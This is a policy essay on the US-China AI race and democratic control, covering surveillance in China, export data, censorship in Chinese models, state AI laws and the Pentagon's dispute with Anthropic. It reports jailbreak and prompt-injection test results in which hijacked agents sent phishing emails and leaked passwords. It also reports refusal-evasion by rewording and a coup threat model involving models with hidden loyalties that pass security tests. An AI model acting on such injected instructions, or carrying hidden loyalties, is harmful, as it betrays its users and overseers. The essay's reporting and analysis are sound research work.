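Anthropic's main example is Xinjiang, where most of China's Uyghurs live. It says state security agencies there have combined facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications, "enabling repression at a scale that humans alone could not achieve". The technology made a large police force more effective but did not replace it. The regional government recruited tens of thousands of extra police in 2016 and 2017, and officers still had to question and detain the people the systems flagged.

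The best quantitative evidence covers China as a whole. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news reports of 9,267 incidents of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 with records of nearly three million government contracts. About 28,000 of the contracts were between facial-recognition companies and police or other security agencies. One, in Heilongjiang province, was for a system covering at least 30 million people. The main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which account for almost 40 per cent of those in Xinjiang, so it is less informative about that region.

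Unrest led local security agencies to sign more of these contracts. In the quarter after a prefecture (the level of government below a province) had about 18 more incidents than usual, its agencies signed roughly 0.7 more contracts; the average was 1.7 a quarter.

It is harder to test whether the technology works, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people turn out to protest. When the weather favoured protest, unrest rose less in places where the police had already bought more facial recognition. An increase of one standard deviation in past purchases, a typical difference between places, cut the effect of the weather by a quarter. Where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, it cut the effect by half. AI that hospitals, schools and banks had bought made no clear difference, so the result probably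 does not just reflect richer or better-run local governments. The one-quarter estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval from almost nothing to about half.

A year after buying the technology, police departments hired fewer people, and a larger share of recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This supports Anthropic's claim about enforcers, although the departments still needed officers. Beraja and colleagues do not think AI is the main source of China's political stability.

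These results concern facial recognition, and there is not yet comparable evidence on what language models do for police. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a narrower question, whether models would help with authoritarian politics. When a model refused one of the 144 requests, a program tried up to 64 reworded versions. In preliminary results, rewording got Chinese models to comply with about three-quarters of the English requests they had first refused, while Claude and Gemini complied with a much smaller share. American safeguards may therefore stop some foreign police forces from misusing the best closed models, but they can't stop a Chinese agency from retraining an open-weight model until it no longer refuses.

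### Surveillance exports

For *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) collected 1,636 international deals in surveillance AI from 2008 to 2021, mostly from company announcements and news reports. China was the largest exporter, but the United States was not far behind:

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Deals, 2008–2021 | 250 | 215 |
| Countries supplied, among the 100 largest economies | 83 | 57 |
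| Average deals per autocracy or weak democracy | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Average deals per mature democracy | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| More sales to autocracies and weak democracies in years of unrest | Yes | No |

The two countries differ most in their customers. After allowing for its exports of other advanced technologies, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. For the United States, the difference was indistinguishable from zero. Autocracies and weak democracies were also 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy from China in a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher, but mature democracies showed no such pattern.

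It is much less certain whether the systems keep autocrats in power. The quality of elections declined more in autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. But Beraja and colleagues do not claim that the purchases caused the decline, since a government that is becoming more repressive may buy cameras, import weapons and harass the opposition at the same time. They also found that one of the 21 countries that bought a lot of this technology during unrest became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought little. With so few cases, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in nine.

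Autocrats also have other suppliers. The average autocracy or weak democracy made 8.5 deals, almost two-thirds with countries other than China and the United States. Germany was second only to China in deals for "smart city" systems, which include urban surveillance. If Chinese companies stopped exporting, many of their customers could buy elsewhere, though perhaps at a higher price or with fewer features designed for political control.

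China's strength in this trade also doesn't depend on having the best general-purpose models. *AI-tocracy* traces part of it to the police, who give companies revenue and data. The police would still be a customer if an American company had a better language model. Within two years of winning a first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 49 per cent. It was also three times as likely to start exporting.

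### What Chinese models will and won't say

Chinese law requires AI services to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. Developers must also register a service with the internet regulator before launching it publicly. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, developers had registered 611 services by November 2025.

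The US government's main test of the results is CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, published in September 2025. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. According to the security news site iHLS, it asked them 190 questions about Chinese history and politics in English and Chinese. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 repeated them in 5 per cent of its answers in English and 12 per cent in Chinese.

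The differences in security were much larger. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on that model were 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. In simulations, the diverted agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over users' passwords.

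These failures are a good reason for a bank or ministry to avoid the models tested, but they are poor evidence that the models carry authoritarian values. They more likely reflect how little work DeepSeek had put into security. Beijing gains nothing when a Chinese company's agent leaks its own customers' passwords, and weak safeguards also make censorship easier to get around. The evaluation also had a political purpose. Trump's AI Action Plan had ordered it, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used it in NIST's announcement to declare that "American AI dominates".

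In CAISI's later test of Kimi K2 Thinking, the model's answers depended heavily on language. Its answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7 per cent in English, and CAISI found it minimally censored in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had expanded its set of questions, so these figures are not comparable with those for DeepSeek V3.1. If the pattern is typical, someone in Malaysia who uses a Chinese model in Chinese will meet much more of Beijing's censorship than a student who uses one in Spanish in Mexico or in Arabic in Egypt.

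Academic studies have looked at refusals as well as slanted answers. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked Chinese and foreign models 145 questions about Chinese politics. CEIAS reports that the Chinese models refused 30 to 60 per cent of the time, and Western models 0 to 3 per cent. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter and less accurate. The gap was smaller on less sensitive questions, so a general difference in quality can't fully explain it. But Pan and Xu compiled the questions in June 2023, and several of the models are now old.

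Liu and colleagues tested newer models, including Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5, with a more precise method. They asked each model for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the names of the cities and the government. In English, the models refused this often:

| Setting of the request | Four Chinese models | Four American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86% | 23% |
| A foreign democracy | 24% | 0% |
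| An invented place | 29% | Under 1% |

Kimi, for example, gave detailed help with organising a petition in a Canadian city but not with the same petition in Chinese cities. The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse requests that involved organising people than requests that only expressed an opinion, even if the aim was to support the government. Political scientists have found that China's social media censors similarly remove calls for collective action more readily than criticism.

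When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap in refusal rates between requests about China and requests about a foreign democracy fell from 62 percentage points to about 20. This was partly because the models more often dodged requests instead of refusing them, for example by sending the user to official channels. Such answers made up 23 per cent of the total in Chinese and 2 per cent in English. A test that counts only refusals would therefore miss much of the censorship.

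The American models in this experiment were also more cautious about China than about anywhere else. In related research, *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial models describe China's institutions and leaders more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English, and linked this to state-controlled media in the training data. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports the same difference for GPT-4o and Claude Opus. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) covers nine models that process both images and text. All nine, Chinese or not, framed their answers more in line with the Chinese state when the prompt was in Chinese, by 3 to 26 percentage points.

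Beijing can influence American models without building better ones, because it controls much of the Chinese-language text they are trained on. An American lead doesn't prevent this, though American companies could reduce the influence by choosing their training data more carefully.

Russian models, like Chinese ones, reflect local censorship. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, a 2025 comparison of how models refuse questions about political figures, found that two Russian models refused very often when asked in Russian. Chinese companies' models refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. Some of these refusals may not reflect censorship, because a model may also decline to answer when it lacks information about a politician.

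### Whether retraining removes the bias

In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. By the company's own assessment, the model reasoned as well as before. It is plausible that retraining can remove refusals without harming reasoning, because developers mostly add refusals late in training and a modest number of new examples can undo them.

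A favourable slant is probably harder to remove if it comes from the huge body of text used in a model's initial training. Someone also has to notice the slant before removing it, and users have less reason to object to a smooth, incomplete answer than to a refusal. Most businesses that download a model to write code or answer customers will never check how it answers questions about Chinese politics.

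Some of the censorship may come from filters that a company runs on its own servers to screen questions and answers. The downloaded model doesn't include those filters, so a user of DeepSeek's app may meet more censorship than someone running the same model on a private computer. Liu and colleagues could not separate the effect of server filters from that of restrictions in the model itself.

### What an American lead would prevent

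The liberal case is weakest where it argues that Chinese repression makes an American lead necessary. Chinese police suppressed unrest with the facial recognition of the 2010s, and the AI they need to monitor messages already exists.

By a rough calculation, such monitoring takes little computing power. Suppose a billion people each write 100 messages a day, and each message is 50 tokens long. That makes 5 trillion tokens a day. At two operations per parameter for each token, a small model with 10 billion parameters would need 10²³ operations to process them all, which the Horinger data centre could do in under an hour. Analysing video takes far more computing power, but police already use specialised systems for that.

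More ambitious forms of repression would need better AI than today's. For example, replacing most police with robots and software agents would require machines that work reliably without supervision. An American lead would delay this in China only by about the length of the lead, which is months at present and would be one to two years if Anthropic's plan worked. The delay is worth having if people use it, for example to negotiate limits or develop tools that protect dissidents, but otherwise Chinese citizens would face the same system a little later.

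Export controls could limit surveillance in China more than a lead in models would, because they restrict how many copies of a model China can run. Monitoring everyone with a small model takes little compute, but assigning a capable agent to follow each suspect around the clock takes a lot. But the party would probably give its security services priority for scarce chips, so companies and ordinary users would feel the shortage first.

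| Feared harm | AI it needs | What an American lead would change |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring speech and movement in China | Already available | Almost nothing |
| Policing in China with few human officers | Better than today's | A delay about as long as the lag |
| Surveillance exports | Already available | Little, unless buyers also switch suppliers |
| Censored answers abroad | Any widely used Chinese model | Something, if the lead also wins users |
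| Chinese military domination of democracies | Far better than any rival's | A great deal, if such domination is possible |

Anthropic partly concedes the point, since it says faster adoption could make up for a weaker model in places such as the party's security apparatus. The liberal case for a lead is therefore strongest for people outside China. It rests mainly on stopping Beijing from coercing other countries, so the doubts about whether AI can give anyone that much power apply here too.

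### How much worse a Chinese lead would be

American companies have also sold surveillance technology to autocrats. Beraja and colleagues found that elections got worse in autocracies and weak democracies that bought these systems during unrest, by about as much whether the systems were American or Chinese, although the American estimate is less certain. Of the 23 American companies in their data, only IBM, Microsoft and Google had announced bans on some of these sales. American firms may have kept quiet about embarrassing deals.

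Defenders of the liberal case can reply that the overall pattern still favours the United States. American sales went mainly to mature democracies, even before Microsoft announced the first of these bans in 2018. American companies also face journalists, courts and shareholders who can object to a sale, while a Chinese company that refused to help its own police would be in serious trouble. But these advantages come from American institutions and don't depend on having a better model. Washington could reduce this harm by restricting surveillance exports, whether or not the United States led in AI.

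A different objection is that open Chinese models make poorer countries more independent, because a hospital or university can adapt one to a local language without relying on a foreign supplier. This benefit is real, and the political drawback looks small for many users because Chinese models are only lightly censored in Spanish and Arabic. But a security ministry gains the same independence. An American company can close the account of a police force that uses its model to hunt dissidents, but Moonshot can't take back a model that the police have already downloaded. The benefit also depends on Chinese companies continuing to release their best models openly. Anthropic said in May 2026 that these companies seemed to be moving away from open releases, although Moonshot has continued them.

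Advocates of an American lead also expect Chinese developers to be more reckless. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". Disclosure is weaker in China. According to Anthropic, only three of the 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had disclosed tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But "carefully" overstates US companies' caution, since OpenAI's agents had attacked other companies' computers two months earlier. China's ruling party is also preoccupied with control, so it might be quicker to shut down an AI that threatened its authority, though nobody has seen it face that choice.

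Bauschard calls the claim that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world "more asserted than demonstrated". He points to a tension in Amodei's essay, in which Amodei warns that AI may escape human control but treats Chinese AI as an obedient tool of the state. Either danger is possible, since nobody knows whether developers will solve the control problem, but the same system cannot both obey the state and escape its control. The more likely advanced AI is to escape its makers, the less it matters which country builds it first.

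If humans do stay in control, the value of racing depends on how much worse Chinese dominance would be than American dominance, but advocates often count only the harm from Chinese dominance. Suppose Chinese dominance would do 10 units of harm, and racing moves 4 percentage points of probability from Chinese to American dominance. If American dominance would be harmless, racing prevents 0.4 units of harm on average. If it would do 4 units of harm, because no country should have unchecked power over the rest, racing prevents only 0.24. Most people who value free speech and elections would still prefer the American outcome, and the records on exports and censorship give them some reason to. How strongly they should prefer it depends on whether elections, courts and a free press could still restrain an American government with such powerful AI.

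## What racing does to democratic control in the United States

Racing could weaken American democracy's checks on power in three ways. It gives politicians a reason to reject regulation, it can concentrate power in a few companies and the presidency, and it puts pressure on AI companies to let security agencies use their models without limits. By December 2026, the race argument had failed to stop states from regulating AI, though it had probably helped to weaken some of their laws. The government's attempt to punish Anthropic for refusing two military uses of its models was more worrying, and courts disagreed about whether the attempt was legal.

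### The campaign against state AI laws

Congress has not passed a general AI safety law, so the states have written most of the rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to ban state AI regulation for ten years as part of Trump's tax bill. Under the Senate version, a state that regulated AI would lose federal subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) calls the ban the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta.

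Its supporters repeatedly talked about China. Arbel and Tokson quote advertisements with the warning "we can't let China get the upper hand". Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, told StateScoop that the United States could not win while it burdened its companies with "a patchwork of conflicting state regulations".

The Senate removed the proposed moratorium on state AI regulation by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* reports that 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed it. The 99–1 vote overstates how strongly senators opposed the moratorium, however. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that Ted Cruz, who had led the campaign for the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed.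 The compromise would have cut the ban to five years and exempted laws that protect children.

Trump then acted without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that its companies needed freedom from "cumbersome regulation" to win. A president can't repeal state laws, so he told the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. He also complained that state laws force "ideological bias" into models and reach beyond state borders. Neither complaint concerns China, so the campaign against these laws would probably continue even without the race argument.

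Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes the later attempts, none of which had become law by the end of November. The most ambitious was a 269-page draft bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of the leading developers, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

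| Date | Attempt | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Ten-year moratorium | Senate removed it |
| December 2025 | Executive order on lawsuits and funding | No court ruling on the state laws |
| March 2026 | White House proposal for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Congress has not enacted it |
| June 2026 | Draft bill with a three-year freeze | House Democrats rejected it within hours |
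| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission statement that federal law can override laws like Colorado's | Still a proposal |
| November 2026 | Trahan's plan for a national minimum that leaves stricter state laws in place | Awaits the new Congress |

The original moratorium would have limited state regulation while setting few minimum standards. Trahan's plan would do nearly the opposite by setting minimum standards that states could exceed. It would raise standards in states that have no AI law, but it would not give companies the single set of rules they say they need.

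### Whether rules slow development

The law professor Gilad Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the bargain behind this campaign, which is to win first and deal with the problems later. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, he argues that the bargain makes sense only if deregulation produces a lasting lead, safety rules cause serious delay, and winning the race makes the country safer even though it has tested its systems less.

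He supports the first point with Arena's ratings, on which the American lead shrank from 9.3 to 1.7 per cent in about a year. Those percentages mean little, like Stanford's later figure, but a Chinese lag of a few months supports the same conclusion. He supports the third by listing dangers that American models can cause as easily as Chinese ones: cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, then help with biological weapons, and eventually systems that nobody can control.

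His claim that good rules cause little delay is the most original part of the argument and the hardest to prove. Britain's financial regulator lets companies test new products under supervision, which cut the time they needed for authorisation by 40 per cent. In the United States, the median review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. These examples show that a well-run review is faster than a badly run one. But an AI company deciding whether to support a new law is comparing review with no review, and in most cases review isn't faster.

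Abiri's evidence from China is more useful. Since 2023 Chinese developers have needed a security assessment before launching a chatbot to the public, and Baidu's Ernie Bot waited about six months for one. The best Chinese models have stayed within months of the American frontier even though their developers face stricter launch rules than any American company, so a duty to publish a safety plan seems unlikely to give China the lead. But China's government dropped a general licensing requirement from its draft rules, which Abiri takes as a sign that each country is loosening its rules for fear of the other.

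Heavy or conflicting rules can still do damage. Abiri himself cites the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, which cost banks more than $50 billion a year. Small banks suffered most, and many stopped offering mortgages or credit lines. The same could happen in AI, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A $2 million legal bill is 20 per cent of revenue for a start-up that earns $10 million, but 0.4 per cent for a company that earns $500 million. Altman told Cruz he found it "very difficult to imagine" complying with 50 different sets of rules.

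Congress could meet that complaint with a single national law, whether strict or weak. Arbel and Tokson want Congress to weigh the costs and benefits of AI rules as it does for medicines and toxic chemicals, counting an American lead as one benefit among several. They object that the race argument prevents this weighing, since almost any rule looks unjustified if the alternative is losing the race.

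### What the states passed anyway

California, New York and Illinois all passed safety laws for frontier developers while this campaign was under way. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with the first state law to require annual independent audits, which will begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

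These laws are a poor example of a harmful patchwork. A company that reports every serious incident within 72 hours will usually meet California's deadline too, and New York's revenue threshold exempts start-ups. The complaint is stronger against the many state laws on particular uses of AI, such as hiring or insurance, which differ much more from one another.

States regulated AI despite the race argument, but the final laws are milder than the bills their legislatures first passed. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, the 2024 safety-testing bill that Andreessen Horowitz had said would help China, and a year later signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. New York's legislature first approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, but the final law caps them at $1 million. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, after Musk's company xAI and the Justice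 Department sued. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

Fear of China can explain only part of this retreat. Companies also complained about cost and vague wording, and Newsom objected mainly that SB 1047 singled out models based on their size rather than how people used them.

### Power in fewer hands

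Anthropic's fear that AI will free China's rulers from relying on human enforcers applies to any government. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) extend it to established democracies in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Suppose a coup needs 100 officers, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of going along with it. The chance that all of them do is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or less than 1 per cent. If AI replaced all but five of them, the chance would rise to 77 per cent. Real officers influence one another, so these figures only illustrate how replacing people could make a coup easier.

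Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen:

- A head of government or military commander could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to that person instead of to the law.
- The leaders of an AI company could build secret loyalties into a model, which would pass its security tests and act on them only after the armed forces had put it to use.
- A few people inside a company or the government could keep the best systems for themselves and use their skills in hacking, strategy and weapons design to overpower everyone else.

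Racing makes each of these more likely. Armed forces in a hurry have less time to check a model for secret loyalties. Secrecy meant to keep methods from China also hides them from Congress and the press. A very long lead over every rival would give a small group the exclusive access that the third route requires. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, that outsiders audit models for secret loyalties, and that companies share their strongest systems with more than one group of overseers.

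None of these coups is possible with the AI of 2026, which can't run an army without people. Competition between American companies is also a safeguard, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has capabilities far beyond the other's. A single national project modeled on the Manhattan Project would remove that safeguard. This makes it the proposal for beating China that most endangers American democracy, even though it would put AI under an elected government.

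So far the companies have gained influence in more ordinary ways. Transformer reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, and that several of his AI advisers came from investors or companies with a stake in the policy. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a campaign group, Leading the Future, which raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry. All of this is legal, and industries with no foreign rival do the same, but the race argument helps AI companies present their commercial interests as national ones.

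The executive branch has gained power too. In June 2026, its order on foreign users led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all customers within days of their release. Some safety proposals would increase that power, including Amodei's plan to let the government block dangerous models. A president could use such a law against a company he disliked, so it would need clear criteria and quick access to a court.

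### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic allowed the Pentagon to use it for work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but forbade its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used its models.

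In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. In January 2026 Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring a similar clause in all the department's AI contracts. In it he promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism". He has also described military AI as a race in which "speed wins".

Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It said Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control. On surveillance, it argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. For example, an agency may lawfully hold far more information about Americans than its staff could read, but a model could read all of it. A promise to use Claude only lawfully might still permit mass surveillance.

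Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The supply chain risk label is meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on military systems. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company.

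The Pentagon relied on two different laws, and Mayer Brown (2026) explains that each has its own route to court. Anthropic therefore sued in both California and Washington, and got opposite results:

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon by 2 to 1 |
| Law at issue | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
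| Security risk | Claude no riskier than other AI models | "Ample support" for the Pentagon's view |
| Constitution | Unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech | No violation |

In California, Judge Rita Lin pointed out that the government had not acted as if it feared sabotage. Days before Hegseth called Claude a danger to national security, he had threatened to treat it as essential to national security. Afterwards his department kept negotiating and told Anthropic "we are very close here". By August, officials were discussing the use of Anthropic's newer Mythos model in sensitive work. Lin concluded that the government had wanted to make a public example of a critic. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers, but not that it could ban contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work.

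The judges in Washington deferred much more to the government. In April, while the United States was fighting Iran, they refused to suspend the designation because they did not want to manage the Pentagon's AI purchases "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At a hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the company were enough to justify the designation, Bloomberg Government reported in *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic lost the case, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting from the final ruling, which is quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

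On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

Each side says it is defending democracy. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, argues that the armed forces can't depend on a supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". When the appeals court refused to suspend the designation, the acting attorney general called the decision a "resounding victory for military readiness" (Fox News, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). Anthropic replies that in a few cases AI can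 "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values". Its request for a rehearing, quoted in *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), says the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

The Pentagon has a point about who should decide, since voters did not elect Amodei and a company that can forbid surveillance could later forbid something the public wants. But Hegseth said he had many other suppliers, so he could have ended the contract and hired one of them. By threatening the rest of Anthropic's business, he also warned every other AI company against setting limits. Congress could settle the question by deciding when the government may use AI to watch Americans or to kill without human approval.

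The dispute is only partial evidence that racing causes such pressure. A government concerned mainly with staying ahead of China would probably not have dropped one of its most capable models. Hegseth's words and actions suggest that he cared more about control than about the race, although talk of a race made his demand for control easier to defend.

### What voters want

When pollsters ask Americans to choose between speed and safety in AI, most choose safety. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, asked whether the country should move as fast as possible to be first with extremely powerful AI, or take a careful approach that kept dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred the careful approach. The wording made that answer attractive by linking it to keeping dangerous tools from terrorists.

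Gallup used more balanced wording in a poll conducted from 25 April to 5 May 2025 for its report *Reward, Risk, and Regulation*. It asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. In Pew's poll of June 2026, more than six in ten worried that AI was developing too fast.

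Neither of the first two questions mentioned working with China or the possibility that China would take the lead if the United States slowed down. The answers show that Americans reject deregulation in general, but not what they would accept if they believed the alternative was Chinese dominance.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, writes that AI was rarely the headline issue, so the result was not a vote on the AI race with China. The results of campaign spending are better evidence of how voters respond to the race argument. Leading the Future, an industry campaign group, had promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority", but Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judges that the industry's groups did poorly and those that favoured AI safety did well.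 A large budget and a warning about China were evidently not enough to win. The new Congress will be friendlier to regulation, but Trump can veto its bills, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

### Whether American institutions can correct the mistakes

Advocates of American leadership can accept all these criticisms and still argue that a flawed democracy is a better leader than a one-party state, because it can correct itself. The events of 2025 and 2026 are good evidence for this. The Senate dropped the moratorium after state officials objected, a judge ruled against the president in favour of a company he had called "radical left", and voters changed who controls Congress. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting the company, their competitor, as did retired military officers and a group of 149 former judges. A Chinese AI company would be very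 unlikely to sue the army over surveillance, and even less likely to win.

Courts can take months to correct the executive, however. Lin's ruling came six months after Trump's order, which is longer than Kimi K3's lag behind the American frontier, and the case in Washington was still open after eight months. An AI system could spread through the armed forces before a court decided whether its use was legal. The April decision also shows that judges defer to the executive when the country is fighting. If they came to treat competition with China as a similar emergency, they might defer for decades. A court order also works only if officials obey it, and that is less certain once AI does the work of people who might have insisted on obeying.

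The United States still compares favourably with China on democratic control, but that is a reason for Washington to protect the institutions behind that advantage. It could do so while giving up little of its lead in AI. Export controls and better security against theft can slow Chinese developers without blocking state laws or requiring AI companies to drop their limits on surveillance.
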